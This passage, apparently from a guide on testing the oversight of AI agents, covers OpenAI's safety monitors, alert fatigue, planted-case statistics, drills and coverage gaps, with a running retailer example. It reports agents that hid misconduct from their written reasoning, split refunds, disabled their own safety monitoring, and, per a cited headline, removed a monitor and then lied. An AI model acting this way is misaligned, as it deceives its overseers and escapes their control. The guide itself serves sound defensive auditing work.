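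Replays that run the agent again are also limited, because a lack of alerts may mean only that the agent did nothing wrong that time. OpenAI tested its July monitor by putting the agent back into situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. But the company notes that an agent doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, and that staff can't rebuild the old environment perfectly. Giving the monitor the old transcript avoids this problem, though it can't show how the agent would react to being paused.

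When a training example triggers one of these alerts, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged, because it has seen models respond to such penalties by continuing the misconduct while hiding it from their written reasoning. The retailer would face the same risk if it trained its agent to cause fewer alerts, since this might only make split refunds harder to find. Changing the payment system removes the agent's ability to split a refund.

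For customers' use of its most capable models, OpenAI runs a version of the system that can pause a conversation and alert the customer's security team. This version doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's own reviewers, so firms that buy agents can't assume that OpenAI's staff will respond for them. The customer has to set up the alerts and assign someone to answer them.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

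False alarms limit how quickly OpenAI can respond. According to Diario TI, the company gets too many to page staff around the clock for all its work. Only alerts from training its most advanced models can page staff at any hour. Other alerts page them only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal coding sessions.

This matters for the replay because the Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation, not in training. An evaluation alert that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and isn't read until 9 a.m. on Monday waits 63 hours, about twice the 30-hour warning in the replay. In August, OpenAI said that the most severe alerts page someone at any hour, so its practice may have changed, or the two accounts may describe different kinds of alert. A buyer told that a system raises alerts within 15 minutes should ask during which hours someone receives them.

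Staff can also stop paying attention to the alerts they do receive. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, people blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with alert fatigue, but people who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start, which could explain part of the difference. Srikumar and Nguyen's burnout figure for security analysts is weaker evidence, because alerts may not have caused the burnout.

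A retailer can measure the effect on its own staff. Suppose it plants 40 false payments in the analyst's queue over a month, placing each at random either among the day's first ten alerts or after the thirtieth. The analyst catches 18 of the 20 early ones and 12 of the 20 late ones. If queue position made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time, so one month's result is suggestive and two or three more months should settle whether the gap is real. If it is, the retailer can split the queue between two people or improve the detector.

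Making the monitor less sensitive is the easier remedy. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version of its July monitor cautious and has since reduced needless interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". It gives no figures for either part of that claim, which would be easier to judge with the monitor's catch rate on the same cases before and after the change.

### Testing the design and the operation

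To test a control's design, the tester applies the written rule to difficult cases, such as an alert at 3 a.m. on a public holiday when the deputy's phone is off, and checks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. To test its operation, the tester compares the recorded times for the last 20 real alerts with the deadlines to see whether people and software did what the rule requires.

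A control can pass a test of its design and fail a test of its operation, or the reverse. OpenAI's reasoning monitors could have worked perfectly on every coding session they covered and still missed the Hugging Face incident, because their design left those evaluations out. Testing the monitors' operation would not have exposed that gap. The retailer could have the opposite problem if its control sheet is excellent but the duty manager's account doesn't have permission to change the agent's limit.

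Official guidance increasingly calls for both kinds of test. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, three US agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for incidents in which advanced AI agents get round their operators' controls. The practices include testing the controls before deploying them. CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025), for the inspectors who audit federal agencies' security, suggests that the results of simulated attacks may be good evidence for some measures. These results show more than a policy document can, but only for the attacks the testers tried.

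### What 20 planted cases can show

Suppose a tester plants 20 faults in the normal queue and the reviewer catches them all. If the reviewer's true catch rate is c and the cases are independent, the chance of this is c^20. As with the rule of three, setting it equal to 5% gives the lowest plausible rate:

> c^20 = 0.05, so c = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

The result therefore shows only that the catch rate is above about 86%, at 95% confidence. A reviewer who misses one real fault in ten would still get a perfect score about 12% of the time.

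| Planted cases caught | Catch rate is probably above |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

At 20 planted cases a month, the retailer would need to catch every one for three months to claim a 95% catch rate, and for 15 months to claim 99%. Testing 50 cases is not enough to support a vendor's advertised 99% catch rate.

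These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. If all 20 are forged receipts with obvious spelling mistakes, the test provides no evidence about good forgeries or split refunds. The tester should base some on real faults and some on near misses, and ask someone who doesn't review the queue to invent others. Reviewers can be told that planted cases exist, but not when they will appear. They have to treat every alert as real until the tester confirms it is a test, or they may dismiss a real one.

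A planted case is most useful if it goes through the whole response. Suppose the detector catches 90% of faults, the reviewer recognises 86% of those, and the duty manager stops the agent in time in 90% of the remaining cases:

> 0.90 × 0.86 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70

The retailer would stop only about 70% of faults in time, although each part looks good by itself. This calculation assumes the three parts fail independently. The real figure could be different if the faults that are hardest to detect are also the hardest to recognise, which is another reason to test all the parts together.

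### Drills

A drill tests the people and the stop button. The tester raises a realistic alert without warning and records when someone acknowledges it, when the agent stops and when it could safely start again. The retailer can include a real stop by setting the limit to $0 for five minutes, which delays about six refunds. A meeting where staff describe what they would do takes less effort, but it won't uncover practical problems such as an expired password for the duty manager.

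CISA drew a similar lesson from a break-in at a US federal agency that had never tested its incident response plan and had nobody continuously reviewing the alerts from its security software. CISA also ran simulated attacks on two organisations and, according to Executive Gov, concluded that processes, communication and structure matter as much as tools in catching a break-in early.

The retailer should hold some drills at night and some when the usual owner is unavailable. It should also practise a case like the one of 27 June, in which the alert is real but the agent seems to be doing little harm. The tester can then see whether the duty manager pauses the agent as the rule requires or finds a reason not to. At the end of every drill, the staff should fix the slowest step and run it again. FedRAMP's *Incident Response* (2026) requires reports after real incidents and continuing review of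 whether response procedures work. The retailer would be wise to write the same kind of report after drills too.

### Checking that the monitoring is running

Comparing payments with log records finds missing logs, but only while the agent is making payments. During periods without payments, the retailer needs a regular signal that the whole system still works.

For example, a separate program could send the agent a test request containing a known fault every five minutes, with payments disabled. The program then checks that the request appears in the log and that the detector flags it. If two tests in a row fail, it calls the duty manager. If the logging software only sent a regular signal that it was running, the retailer could miss a failure where the log still works but no longer reaches the detector. The retailer has to exclude the 288 daily test requests from its refusal and escalation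 rates to avoid distorting them.

The program has to run somewhere the agent can't change and have its own way to reach the duty manager. OpenAI has reported that agents weakened its monitoring while working on software, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

### How much of the agent's work is covered

Even a perfect score on planted cases doesn't cover work that the monitors never see. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic was unmonitored in March. Four months later, the Hugging Face incident began in evaluations, which that percentage didn't include. The figure may have been accurate, but anyone who applied it to all of OpenAI's agents would have been badly misled.

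By October, OpenAI said it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model. It was also monitoring most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This coverage is much broader, but the share of that work left unmonitored is unknown.

Measuring coverage, like checking that a review file is complete, requires a count from a separate system:

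> coverage = runs that the monitors checked ÷ all runs, including those outside the monitored systems

The retailer might learn from its model supplier's bill that its monitors cover only 80% of agent runs. The monitors check all 2,000 daily requests on its website, but the bill shows about 2,500 runs a day. The other 500 come from a phone app that another team launched in the spring. If the app's agent handles furniture and can pay out up to $1,000 at a time, the unmonitored runs could pay out more money than all the monitored runs.
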